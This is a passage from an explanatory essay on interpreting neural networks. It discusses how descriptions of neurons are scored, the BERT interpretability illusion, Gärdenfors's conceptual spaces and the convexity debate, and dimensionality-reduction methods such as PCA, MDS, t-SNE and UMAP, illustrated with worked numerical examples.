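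A high score can also overstate how accurate a description is. *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* discusses a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If a model describes it only as "the word 'stop'", that description will predict every real activation, along with many false ones. Suppose the feature fires, always at the same strength, in 100 passages out of a million, and "stop" appears in those and in 900 others. Over the full million, the broad description's predictions have a correlation of only 0.32 with the real activations. But scoring a million passages takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use a small sample, half of it strongly activating passages and half random ones. With 25 of each, the random half will almost certainly contain no "stop", and the broad description will get a perfect score of 1.

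Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined 18 ways of scoring descriptions and found that many of them fail in this way. Their example is a "pets" neuron and six pictures. The neuron is active for two dogs and a cat, but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap |
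|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" scores no higher than "animal", which is too broad, on the first measure, and no higher than "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow, on the second. It does score highest on overlap, which is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either.

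Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general tests. They took the correct labels for a neuron and either deleted half of them at random or added random false ones until there were twice as many. A sound score should get worse in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores passed, among them overlap and ordinary correlation. When they added false labels, ordinary correlation fell for more than 99 per cent of neurons, but correlation on a sample of top and random inputs fell for only about 60 per cent. Perhaps the most common check is to ask people whether the most strongly activating examples fit the description. That score never fell when false labels were added, because it leaves out every input on which the neuron is inactive.

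### Thresholds and datasets

Many of these scores require a decision about when a unit counts as active. A unit might have an activation of 0.9 for dogs, 0.6 for wolves, 0.4 for foxes and 0.1 for cats. It counts as a dog detector if the threshold is 0.8, but as a detector of the dog family if the threshold is 0.3. Oikarinen and colleagues found that no single threshold works well for all neurons, and that scores which use the full range of activation do somewhat better than those that treat a unit as either active or inactive. Using only the top examples amounts to setting a very high threshold, so recent work often samples more widely. *DECODE* (2026), for instance, takes five examples from each of four bands of activation strength.

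The choice of dataset can matter even more. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a language model from Google whose final layer represents a sentence by 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that activated it most. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and reported historical events, and those from novels described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. A description of the neuron based on only one of these datasets would have been clear but wrong.

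Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top examples for neurons, against 14 per cent of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the source of the text, and neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four text collections. Random directions in the same space gave similar results to neurons, with patterns in 82 per cent of sets.

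Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to several causes. The four collections occupy different regions of the model's state space, so the sentences farthest along any direction come from a different region in each collection. Sentences that lie close together also tend to be alike, so the top ten will often share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to it. People are also good at seeing patterns, and some annotators found far more than others.

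The study also found words whose frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's axis, so it does not show that all directions are meaningless. Between 23 and 30 per cent of word–neuron pairs showed this pattern in any single collection, and 1.9 per cent showed it in all four, far more than chance would produce. The "neurons" were coordinates of a layer's output, not units just after a nonlinearity, so the result for random directions may not carry over to ordinary hidden units.

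### When the right word is missing

No set of examples would give us an English word for what unit 2 of the tomato network computes. Vague descriptions in ordinary language can hide this problem. Atkinson and Feucht note that many of the best-scoring descriptions are extremely vague, and they quote a suggestion by Jing Huang and colleagues that a programming language might be a better medium for descriptions.

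Concept induction is an attempt to get exact descriptions. Its vocabulary comes from an ontology, a formal catalogue of classes and the relations between them, such as "every tractor is a vehicle". Images that strongly excite a unit serve as positive examples, and images that barely excite it serve as negative ones. A program then searches for a logical expression that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. If the positive images show tractors or harvesters in fields, and the negative ones show empty fields or tractors in garages, the program might return "contains a vehicle and a field". The investigator then tests the expression on new images.

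Earlier studies of this kind described neurons with the names of objects and looked only at a network's last dense layer. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) extended the method to three depths in four image classifiers and used measured properties, such as edges and textures, instead of object names. Of 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a property, 27.4 per cent held up on images not used in the search. The share averaged 40.2 per cent in middle layers and 12.0 per cent in deep ones. It may drop because deep neurons respond to things that measures of texture cannot express.

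The method's main limit is that the program can only combine terms already in its ontology, so a unit like the one in the tomato network will get the nearest available expression or none. The choice of images can also change the result, as the choice of text did for BERT. And the terms may not mean much to a person, since an exact statement about a texture filter's response is not yet a concept.

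A description may also fail because people look for what the examples contain. *What is Missing?* (2026) deals with neurons that respond to the absence of a concept. The images that activate such a neuron most strongly might show a beach, a kitchen and a car park, with nothing in common except that nobody is in them.

### Causes without effects

All the descriptions so far concern what makes a unit active, not what its activity does to the rest of the network. In the tomato network, unit 2 feeds into the output with a weight of −2, so it counts against the answer "ripe". Changing that weight to +2 would leave the unit's activity the same for every tomato, so its top examples, description and score would also stay the same. But the output for the overripe tomato would rise from 0.5 to 4.9, and the network would classify it as ripe.

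For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish input-based descriptions from output-based ones and limit their scoring tests to input-based descriptions. Output-based descriptions require an intervention. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses steering, a deliberate change to a feature's activity, to get a language model to describe the feature.

### Testing a description

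A description should predict activity on inputs that were not used to write it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate articles for writing and testing descriptions, and has two language models each test the other's descriptions. Given the BERT result, it also makes sense to take the test material from a different kind of source. The scoring data can have flaws too, such as the structural shortcuts reported in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026).

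The test should also include near misses, which resemble the activating inputs but do not activate the unit. For the "don't stop" feature, "the bus will stop here" would be one. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests each description on 20 activating passages, 10 that leave the feature completely inactive and 10 near misses. The score is the average of the accuracy on the activating passages and the accuracy on the other 20. If the near misses all contained "stop", the description "the word 'stop'" would correctly classify all 20 activating passages but only half of the others, for a score of 0.75. Without the near misses, it would probably score 1. For its hard cases, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* instead chooses passages that activate a similar feature but not the one under test.

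Another easy check is to swap descriptions between features and see whether each feature's own description scores higher. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) did this for features in models that control robots from camera images and instructions. The score is the chance that a clip with the feature active is ranked as a better match for the description than a clip without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.76, and 11 of 12 descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones. But one description scored 0.97 where shuffled ones scored 0.92, because several features on the same task responded to similar movements. Another scored 0.42, worse than guessing. The study treats individual descriptions as hypotheses, which seems right because each rested on about two dozen clips.

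An automated investigator can also make its own test cases. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a system in which a language model proposes what a visual unit responds to, generates or edits images to check, and revises its proposal. But images generated to test a description are biased toward it. If someone generates pictures of dogs to test the description "dog", the pet neuron will respond to all of them, and the test won't show that it also responds to cats.

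Perfectly predicting unit 2's activity from the inputs would not distinguish the tomato network from the version with the reversed weight, but setting the unit to zero does. For the overripe tomato, this raises the output from 0.5 to 2.7 in the original network and lowers it from 4.9 to 2.7 in the altered one. Tests on inputs are still needed, because switching on either symbol by hand stops the car in all three driving networks, whatever that symbol normally responds to.

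Bills and colleagues also proposed a score that combines prediction with intervention. It replaces a neuron's real activations with the ones predicted from its description and measures how much the model's output probabilities change:

score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

D(predicted) is the average change in the output under this replacement, and D(average) is the change when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. A score of 1 means the predicted activity produces the same output as the real activity, and 0 means the description is no more useful than a constant. The score detects errors that affect the model's behaviour, but it does not identify the neuron's effect. It also takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues relied mostly on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

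## Conceptual spaces as a level in between

Someone who has no word for what a network's activity tracks may still be able to place it on a few scales. For example, people can describe a colour they have no name for by its hue, saturation and brightness. Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces starts from such scales and treats words as names for regions in the space they form.

### Dimensions, domains and regions

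Gärdenfors calls the scales quality dimensions. Each has its own geometry. Weight is a line that starts at zero, because nothing has a negative weight, whereas hue is a circle. Some dimensions always occur together. Nothing can have a hue without also having a brightness and an intensity, so these three form one domain, colour. Taste and shape are separate domains.

Each object's colour is a point in the colour domain, where orange lies nearer to yellow than to blue. A property such as "red" is a region of a single domain. A concept such as "apple" combines regions from several domains (colour, shape, taste, texture). It also includes weights for how much each domain matters and a record of which values tend to occur together, such as the colour and ripeness of a fruit.

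These dimensions describe how things seem to people, which can differ from how physics describes them, so researchers have to discover them by experiment. Gärdenfors regarded the dimensions of taste, for example, as unsettled. People seemed to have receptors for salt, sour, sweet and bitter, which suggested four dimensions. Henning proposed in 1916 that tastes form a tetrahedron with these four at the corners, and speculated that every taste mixes at most three of them, so that all tastes would lie on the tetrahedron's faces. Other models have more than four basic tastes.

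Some dimensions are probably innate, but people learn others. Until about age five, children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass. Physics students learn to separate mass from weight, though the senses give little evidence of the difference. Gärdenfors wrote in 2004 that the theory was hard to apply mainly because researchers had worked out the relevant dimensions for little besides perception.

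Vowels are one of the successes of the conceptual-spaces approach. Phoneticians found that two frequencies, called the first and second formants, are generally enough to identify a vowel at a given pitch. When Fairbanks and Grubb plotted American vowels on these two axes in 1961, the examples of each vowel filled a compact region. Speakers had told vowels apart long before anyone knew about formants, so a category can be in use, and have a simple shape, before anyone has found the axes on which the shape is simple. Investigators hope roughly the same is true of the categories in a trained network.

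### Grounding symbols in regions

The theory offers an answer to Harnad's symbol grounding problem by tying symbols to something besides other symbols. If the word "red" in a program names a region of colour space, and a camera supplies points in that space, the program can check whether a new point falls inside the region and how close it is to the centre. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio, in *Conceptual Spaces for Computer Vision Representations*, proposed a vision system of this kind, in which sensor data ground the symbols.

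Gärdenfors made the stronger claim that conceptual spaces solve the problem. On this view, the meaning of a symbol is its region, and the outside world matters only when someone asks whether a sentence is true. This seems to skip a step. A region in a space of three unlabelled numbers has nothing to do with colour unless something connects the numbers to light. Sensors make that connection in the vision system, and eyes make it in people, so much of the grounding happens before there are any regions to name.

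Gärdenfors argued that a conceptual level is needed even though a network's state space, like a conceptual space, has points, distances and regions. His reason was that a conceptual space has few dimensions, sorted into domains, while an ordinary network does no such sorting and usually depends on a designer who has already decided what its inputs are about. Designers can build more structure into the network, but then they have supplied the conceptual level themselves, as Freeborn did by giving an astronomy network a model of elliptical orbits.

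More recent designs still add the level by hand. The network in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* has a separate vector of 20 numbers for each category. The vector for "apple" sets up the rest of the network to judge whether a picture shows an apple. The vector is compact, but because training chooses its numbers, any one of them is not guaranteed to mean something to a person. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (Lieto, Chella and Frixione, 2017) describes hybrid systems that use a conceptual space for quick categorisation by typical traits and symbols for slower, explicit inference.

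### Why nearest-prototype categories are convex

Gärdenfors proposed that only convex regions can be natural concepts. A region is convex if, for any two points in it, every point between them is also in it. In symbols, if x and y are in the region, then so is tx + (1 − t)y for every t from 0 to 1. For example, if two shades are red, any shade between them should also be red.

Goodman's "grue" is not convex in a space where one axis is hue and the other is the date on which someone first examines a thing. Grue covers green things first examined before a certain date and blue things first examined after it, and a straight line from the first group to the second leaves the region. But one could choose other axes on which grue is convex and green is not. Convexity is therefore a reason to prefer green to grue only if there is an independent reason to use hue as an axis, and for Gärdenfors that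 reason comes from perception.

One argument for convexity comes from prototypes. In experiments that began in the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and others found that people consider some members of a category more typical than others. For instance, they judge a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. One would expect such judgements if categories are convex regions, because a convex region has more and less central points. Convexity also follows if a person remembers only one prototype for each category and assigns each new thing to the nearest one, provided that distance is ordinary straight-line distance.

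The proof takes a few lines. A point x is closer to prototype p than to prototype q when

|x − p|² < |x − q|²

Expanding both sides gives |x|² − 2x·p + |p|² < |x|² − 2x·q + |q|². The term |x|² cancels, which leaves

2x·(q − p) < |q|² − |p|²

This condition is linear in x, so the points that satisfy it form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space is convex, because if two points satisfy a linear inequality, so does any weighted average of them. With more than two prototypes, the category of p contains the points that satisfy the condition for every other prototype. The category is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex because the line segment between any two of its points lies in every one of those half-spaces.

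If two categories have prototypes at (0, 0) and (4, 0), a point (x, y) belongs to the first category when it is closer to the first prototype. This means x² + y² < (x − 4)² + y², which simplifies to x < 2, so the boundary is the vertical line halfway between the prototypes. The points (1, 3) and (1.5, −2) are both to its left, and so is their midpoint (1.25, 0.5). A third prototype at (0, 4) adds the condition y < 2, which moves (1, 3) into the third category and reduces the first category to a quarter of the plane. This way of dividing a space is called a Voronoi tessellation.

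### The case against convexity

In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, the philosopher Hernández-Conde argued that none of the reasons for convexity makes it necessary. Typicality requires only star-shapedness, a weaker condition in which every point between a member and the prototype also belongs to the category. A five-pointed star meets this condition around its centre, but it is not convex because the line between two neighbouring tips leaves the figure. The evidence from colours and vowels concerns perception, and abstract concepts might be different.

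The proof above also depends on how one measures distance. Hernández-Conde considers the family

d(x, y) = (Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where p = 2 gives ordinary distance and p = 1 gives city-block distance, the length of a walk along a grid of streets. Let the prototypes be (0, 0) and (4, 2), with p = 1. The point (2.8, 0) is 2.8 from the first and 3.2 from the second, and (0.8, 4) is 4.8 from the first and 5.2 from the second, so both belong to the first category. Their midpoint (1.8, 2) is 3.8 from the first and only 2.2 from the second, so it does not. This matters because people's judgements need not match ordinary distance exactly. In one experiment from 1972, the best-fitting value of p for dimensions that come as a package was 1.7.

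Ordinary distance does not guarantee convexity either if some categories are given more weight than others. Hernández-Conde imagines someone who has seen hundreds of dogs but few foxes and is therefore more likely to call an unfamiliar animal a dog. One way to model this is to multiply the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples seen. If the person has seen one fox, the factor is 2 for foxes and close to 1 for dogs. With the dog prototype at (0, 0) and the fox prototype at (4, 0), the points (4, 3) and (4, −3) are each 5 from the dog prototype and 3 from the fox prototype. The weighting doubles the 3 to 6 and barely changes the 5, so both points count as dogs. The point halfway between them is the fox prototype, which counts as a fox, so the dog region is not convex.

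This example also violates the weaker condition. The point (10, 0) is 10 from "dog" and 6 from "fox". The weighting doubles the distance to "fox" to 12, so the point counts as a dog even though the fox prototype lies directly between it and the dog prototype. Few people would call an animal a dog if it differed from a typical dog in the same way a fox does, but to a greater degree. The weighting rule is therefore a proof of possibility but not yet a plausible account of how people categorise.

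Gärdenfors replied in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*. He accepted much of the mathematics but denied that it harms the theory. He had proposed convexity as an empirical prediction, which would have no content if it could not fail. He agreed that prototypes alone require only star-shaped regions, but said that he was deliberately predicting more. He also did not base convexity on prototypes, since "long" and "heavy" have no prototype but each covers a convex stretch of its dimension. He knew of no psychological data that supported the weighting by number of examples.

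They also disagreed about particular concepts. Hernández-Conde pointed out that the outline of an apple has a dent and so is not convex. Gärdenfors answered that the prediction is about the space of shapes, where each whole outline is a single point. The prediction requires any shape between two apple shapes to be an apple shape too, and those outlines can have dents. Swans were another proposed counterexample, since they are black or white. Gärdenfors replied that colour does not help to define swans, and that people would accept a yellow bird as a swan if it were like one in every other way.

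The reply about apples is right, but the prediction can't be tested until someone specifies the space of shapes, as Gärdenfors admitted. The reply about swans is riskier, because if one may drop a domain whenever a concept has a gap in that domain, no gap can count against convexity. The prediction can be tested only where researchers have established the dimensions and the relevant domains beforehand, as they did for vowels.

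Some researchers who use the theory have given up strict convexity. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, define concepts as star-shaped sets with blurred edges, which can represent correlations within a concept. Gärdenfors has kept the convexity requirement, and *Applications of Convexity in Semantics for Natural Language* (2024) presents it as a general constraint on what words can mean.

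### Convexity inside trained networks

Investigators can also test the prediction in a trained network, because they can record every point and try out the points in between. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) tested it in five networks in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*. The networks classified photographs (1,000 classes), spoken digits (10), newsgroup posts (20 topics), movement recorded at the wrist (four levels of activity) and images of blood cells (eight types).

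Each network had first learned general patterns from data without class labels. The researchers then made two versions of it. For the pretrained version, they left the network unchanged and trained only a final linear layer to assign the classes. For the fine-tuned version, they trained the network itself further on the labels. They grouped inputs by the class the network predicted, even when the prediction was wrong, and measured convexity at each layer in two ways.

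The Euclidean score measures how much of the straight line between two activation vectors from the same class stays in that class. The researchers took two inputs from the same class, found their activation vectors in a given layer and marked ten evenly spaced points on the line between them. They fed each point into the remaining layers and recorded the predicted class. If the network assigned eight of the ten points to the original class, the pair scored 0.8.

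A straight line may pass through states that no real input produces, such as the points inside the clock's circle. The graph score avoids this by using only real data. The researchers linked each activation vector to its ten nearest neighbours, then found the shortest path along these links between two members of a class. The score is the share of intermediate vectors on the path that belong to the class. It is 1 if the two members are direct neighbours and 0 if no path connects them.

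If classes were assigned at random, the graph score would be about one divided by the number of classes, or 0.05 for the 20 newsgroup topics. Tětková and colleagues found scores well above chance in all five kinds of data, and fine-tuning generally raised them. In the pretrained movement network, the Euclidean score rose from about 80 per cent in the first layer measured to 100 per cent in the last.

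The 100 per cent follows from the form of the network's final step, not from learning. That step gives each class k a score wₖ·z, where z is the last activation vector, and chooses the class with the highest score. Class k beats class j when (wₖ − wⱼ)·z > 0, which is again a half-space, so the region for each class is convex whatever the weights are. Tětková and colleagues prove this. The evidence about learning comes from the earlier layers, because the nonlinear steps after them could bend or split a region.

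The graph score stayed below 100 per cent even in the last layer. A class can occupy one convex region while its examples form separate clumps, and the shortest chain of neighbours between clumps may pass through a different class. Tětková and colleagues suggest this explanation for the movement data, where plots of the activity showed clumps.

They then asked whether convexity helps learning, as Gärdenfors had suggested it does in people. For each class, they compared convexity before fine-tuning with recall afterwards, meaning the share of the class's examples that the fine-tuned network recognised. The correlation was 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean one, each with a margin of 0.06. Tětková and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a strong association. It is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent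 of the variation in recall. The correlation may also arise because classes that are easy to tell apart from the others score well on both convexity and recall.

The results suggest that classes tend to be roughly convex well before the layer where the network's design forces them to be. Lars Kai Hansen, who led the work, went further, telling the Technical University of Denmark that convexity "might be a fundamental property that emerges naturally as machines learn", as Jensen (2025) reports in *Peeking inside AI brains*. In a follow-up, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that convexity in image-recognising transformers correlates with how well the models match human behaviour.

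Convexity is useful to measure in networks because the score doesn't depend on the arbitrary axes of a network's units. Rotating, stretching or shifting a space keeps straight lines straight, so a convex region remains convex. For the same reason, the score can't help choose better axes. A convex "cat" region in a 768-dimensional layer still has 768 dimensions, most of them unnamed. Gärdenfors's theory combines regions of a simple shape with a few meaningful dimensions, and these experiments test only the shape.

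### Can two networks share a concept?

If a concept is a region of a space, people with different spaces would seem to have different concepts. Warglien and Gärdenfors (2013) argue in *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds* that convexity still lets these people agree on a meaning. Their argument uses fixed points, points that a mapping leaves where they are.

Suppose a speaker describes a shade, somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1. The listener interprets the description on a slightly different scale and answers with an example, which the speaker interprets in turn. If each round changes the speaker's shade x to 0.5x + 0.2, a conversation that starts at 0.8 goes to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, and approaches 0.4, a fixed point that the exchange leaves unchanged. Any continuous exchange that stays within one unbroken stretch of shades, end points included, has at least one fixed point.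 If the concept consisted of two stretches, 0 to 0.2 and 0.8 to 1, an exchange that turned x into 1 − x would send every shade to the other stretch and never settle. The theorem guarantees that a stable meaning exists, but not that two speakers will find it.

Philosophers had debated a harder version of the problem, in which the two systems do not have the same number of dimensions. In the 1980s Paul Churchland proposed state-space semantics, in which an internal state gets its meaning from its position in the state space of a brain or network, so states with similar positions have similar meanings. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in their book *Holism* (1992) that positions are comparable only within the same space, and that Churchland had not explained what makes two spaces the same. If the axes are neurons, no two brains share a space, because their neurons do not match. If the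 axes are properties, such as redness, the theory needs an account of what makes an axis stand for redness, which is what it was meant to provide.

The objection also applies to conceptual spaces, whose axes are properties. Gärdenfors can say that perception fixes these axes, but someone studying a network's hidden layer does not start with axes fixed in this way.

In 1998, Churchland answered by comparing distances between points instead of their coordinates. His answer drew on experiments by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, which they published in 2000 as *Content and cluster analysis*. In the tomato networks, one layer had three units and another had two, so their activation vectors can't be compared directly. But each layer gives a distance between any two tomatoes, and those distances can be compared.

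| Pair of tomatoes | Distance, three units | Distance, two units |
|---|---|---|
| Ripe and also ripe | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Ripe and overripe | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Also ripe and overripe | 1.12 | 0.72 |
| Also ripe and green | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| Ripe and green | 1.56 | 1.30 |
| Green and overripe | 2.06 | 1.73 |

The six distances come in the same order in both layers, and the correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.98. The two layers arrange the tomatoes in almost the same way, even though no unit in one matches a unit in the other.

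Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort colours from measurements of reflected light, varying the input encoding and the number of hidden units. The distances between hidden activation vectors correlated highly across encodings, and also across networks of different sizes once these had enough hidden units for the task. Two networks can therefore have the same similarity structure even with different numbers of units, which removes the part of the objection about neurons.

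Networks with the same structure may not have the same concepts. In the self-driving example, networks A and B have exactly the same distances between the four scenes, because B only swaps the two symbols, yet only A's symbols mean what their names suggest. The comparison also depends on an investigator, who pairs up points that the same tomato produced. Without that outside information, some structures can be matched in several ways. For example, four colours spaced evenly around a circle have the same distances after a quarter turn, which would match red with yellow and green with blue. An answer to Fodor and Lepore's question about what makes a state stand for redness needs to mention red things as well as distances.

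Later work applied the same kind of comparison to larger networks. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* compares image classifiers of two designs. Within each design, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. In one design, every network classified between 84.4 and 85.9 per cent of test images correctly. For each network, the study recorded the activity produced by 1,000 images and calculated the distance between every pair of activity patterns. These distances differed more between networks in the deeper layers, so networks with nearly the same accuracy could still arrange the images differently.

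Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models become more alike as they become more capable, because they all model the same world. They compared image models with one another and, using captioned pictures, with language models. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours in the image model, then counted how many of those neighbours' captions were also among the nearest neighbours of the picture's own caption in the language model. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the agreement was still modest, with a score of about 0.16, or roughly one shared neighbour in six.

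Part of this trend may come from the way researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), found that larger networks get higher similarity scores even when their representations have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still placed many of the same items near each other, but the distances between those items no longer matched. This is weaker than what Churchland's reply needs, because that reply compared the distances themselves. Separately trained models may therefore group many of the same things together without sharing a measure of how alike those things are.

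## Reducing many dimensions to a few

A conceptual space has a handful of axes, while a layer of a language model may have thousands. Dimensionality reduction maps data with many coordinates to data with few, preserving chosen relations such as the distances between points. Most methods are older than today's networks, and they work on any list of vectors, including activation vectors.

### Self-organising maps

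Gärdenfors pointed to Kohonen's self-organising map as one way to get from a network's activity to fewer dimensions. The map is a grid of units, usually flat, and each unit has a weight vector w with as many entries as the input. Training takes one input x at a time. The program finds the winner, which is the unit whose weight vector is closest to x, and then moves the winner and its neighbours on the grid toward x:

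w ← w + αh(x − w)

The learning rate α sets the size of the move. The factor h is 1 for the winner and shrinks with distance from it on the grid.

Suppose a map has three units in a row, with weight vectors (0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.8), and the input is the ripe tomato with redness 0.9 and softness 0.6. The third unit wins because it is closest, at a distance of 0.22. With α = 0.5, it moves halfway to the tomato, to (0.85, 0.7). If h is 0.5 for a direct neighbour, the middle unit moves a quarter of the way, to (0.6, 0.525). If h is 0 for units farther away, the first unit does not move.

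Neighbouring units move together, so they come to respond to similar inputs. The output for a new input is the winning unit's position on the grid, so an activation vector with a thousand entries becomes a row number and a column number. The map preserves neighbourhoods as far as a flat grid allows, but not distances. More units come to represent common kinds of input, so a step of one column can mean a small difference in one part of the map and a large one elsewhere.

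### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. Suppose someone measures the width and height of many objects in centimetres and summarises the variation in a covariance matrix:

C = [[3, 1], [1, 3]]

Each measurement has a variance of 3, and the covariance of 1 means that wider objects tend to be taller. Along a direction at angle θ to the width axis, the variance is 3cos²θ + 2 sinθ cosθ + 3sin²θ, which simplifies to 3 + sin 2θ. This peaks at 4 when θ is 45 degrees and falls to 2 at 135 degrees. The principal components are therefore (1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying them by C stretches them by factors of 4 and 2 without changing their directions. A computer can find directions with this property even when there are thousands of measurements. The total variance is 6, so the first component accounts for two thirds of it.

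The analyst goes from two dimensions to one by keeping only the first component. An object 2 cm wider and 1 cm taller than average gets the coordinate (2 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.12. Converting this back gives 1.5 cm wider and 1.5 cm taller, which preserves the average of the two deviations but loses the difference between them.

The calculation produced only the pairs (1, 1) and (1, −1). A person who knows that the numbers are widths and heights can call the first component "size", since width and height rise together along it, and the second "elongation", since one rises as the other falls. If the numbers had been the activations of two hidden units, the arithmetic would have been the same, but we would have had no names for the components.

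The components also depend on the scale of the measurements. If someone records height in half-centimetres, every height value doubles and the matrix becomes [[3, 2], [2, 12]]. The first component is now about (0.21, 0.98), which is nearly height alone, and accounts for 83 per cent of the variance. The "size" component is gone, although the objects are the same. Similarly, units in a network with a large range of activity can dominate the components even if the rest of the network makes little use of them.

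### Multidimensional scaling

Multidimensional scaling uses the differences between things and needs no measurements of the things themselves, so it is the usual way to build a conceptual space from psychological data. As Bechberger and Kypridemou (2018) describe in *Mapping Images to Psychological Similarity Spaces Using Neural Networks*, people rate how different the items in each pair are, and the researcher chooses a number of dimensions. A program then arranges the items as points so that the distances between them match the average ratings as closely as possible.

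Suppose people rate A and B as 3 apart, B and C as 4, and A and C as 5. Three points in a plane can match these ratings exactly, as the corners of a right-angled triangle. Three points on a line can't, because the longest distance would have to equal the sum of the other two, and 3 + 4 is 7. The line arrangement with the smallest squared error has distances of 2.33, 3.33 and 5.67. Researchers run the program with different numbers of dimensions and usually choose a small number beyond which the fit hardly improves.

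People may not use a rating scale evenly, so a nonmetric version of the method uses only the order of the ratings. Bechberger and Kühnberger compared the two versions in *Generalizing Psychological Similarity Spaces to Unseen Stimuli* (2019) and got similar results. They recommended the nonmetric version because it assumes less.

Collecting the ratings takes a lot of work, since sixty items make 1,770 pairs. Some studies instead ask participants to arrange a batch of items on a screen, with similar ones close together. The method also gives no rule for placing a new item, so adding one means collecting more ratings and running the program again.

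### t-SNE and UMAP

Most scatter plots that show a network's activity as separate coloured clusters come from t-SNE or UMAP. *Algebraic Topology for Data Scientists* (2023) contrasts these methods, which favour the distances between near neighbours, with PCA and multidimensional scaling, which are meant to preserve all pairwise distances.

t-SNE gives each pair of points a weight that falls off quickly with distance. It adjusts the rate of fall-off around each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a number that the user sets. It then arranges the points on a plane, calculates new weights from the distances there, and moves the points to reduce

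Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the original weight for points i and j, and qᵢⱼ is the weight on the plane. Since pᵢⱼ multiplies each term, pulling close neighbours apart is costly. Putting distant points next to each other costs much less.

McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced the other method in *UMAP* (2018). It links each point to its nearest neighbours, weights the links, and looks for a flat layout with similar links. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) lists UMAP's assumptions, including that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface. Real data rarely are, so UMAP in effect measures distance on a different scale around each point. A clump with neighbours 0.1 apart can come out about the same size as one with neighbours 1 apart. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) calls this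 loss of density UMAP's main limitation.

The size of a cluster on a t-SNE or UMAP plot is a poor guide to how varied its members are, and the distance between two clusters is a poor guide to how different they are. The number of clusters can change with the settings, and random data can form convincing clusters if the number of neighbours is small. UMAP preserves the overall layout better than t-SNE, according to *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025), but no method can avoid distortion altogether. For example, the surface of a doughnut can't be laid flat without cutting it or letting parts of it overlap. These plots are useful for finding groups of similar inputs to examine, but they are weak evidence about how the groups are arranged.

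### Why the axes have no names

Distances do not change when a space rotates. If R is a rotation matrix, then RᵀR is the identity matrix, and

|Rx − Ry|² = (x − y)ᵀRᵀR(x − y) = |x − y|²

Similarity ratings can't show whether people compare objects by width and height or by size and elongation, because the distances between objects are the same on both pairs of axes. For example, if one object is 2 cm wider and 1 cm taller than average and another is only 1 cm taller, they are 2 cm apart on the axes of width and height. On the axes of size and elongation, their coordinates are (2.12, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are also 2 cm apart. Multidimensional scaling may therefore return either pair of axes or any rotation of them.

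The horizontal and vertical axes of a t-SNE or UMAP plot are arbitrary for the same reason. A self-organising map works equally well when mirrored. PCA chooses particular axes, but only by variance. If the covariance matrix is [[3, 0], [0, 3]], every direction has the same variance, so there is no unique first component.

Names for the directions in a reduced space have to come from additional information. *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2021) describes a study by Bechberger and Scheibel in which 62 people rated the visual similarity of 60 line drawings of everyday objects. Multidimensional scaling turned the ratings into spaces with different numbers of dimensions, and three to five dimensions gave a good balance between compactness and detail. The researchers also had people rate the drawings separately on aspect ratio,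 the curvature of the lines, and orientation. Each quality varied along a straight direction in the space, so that direction could be named after it.

### Two smaller gaps

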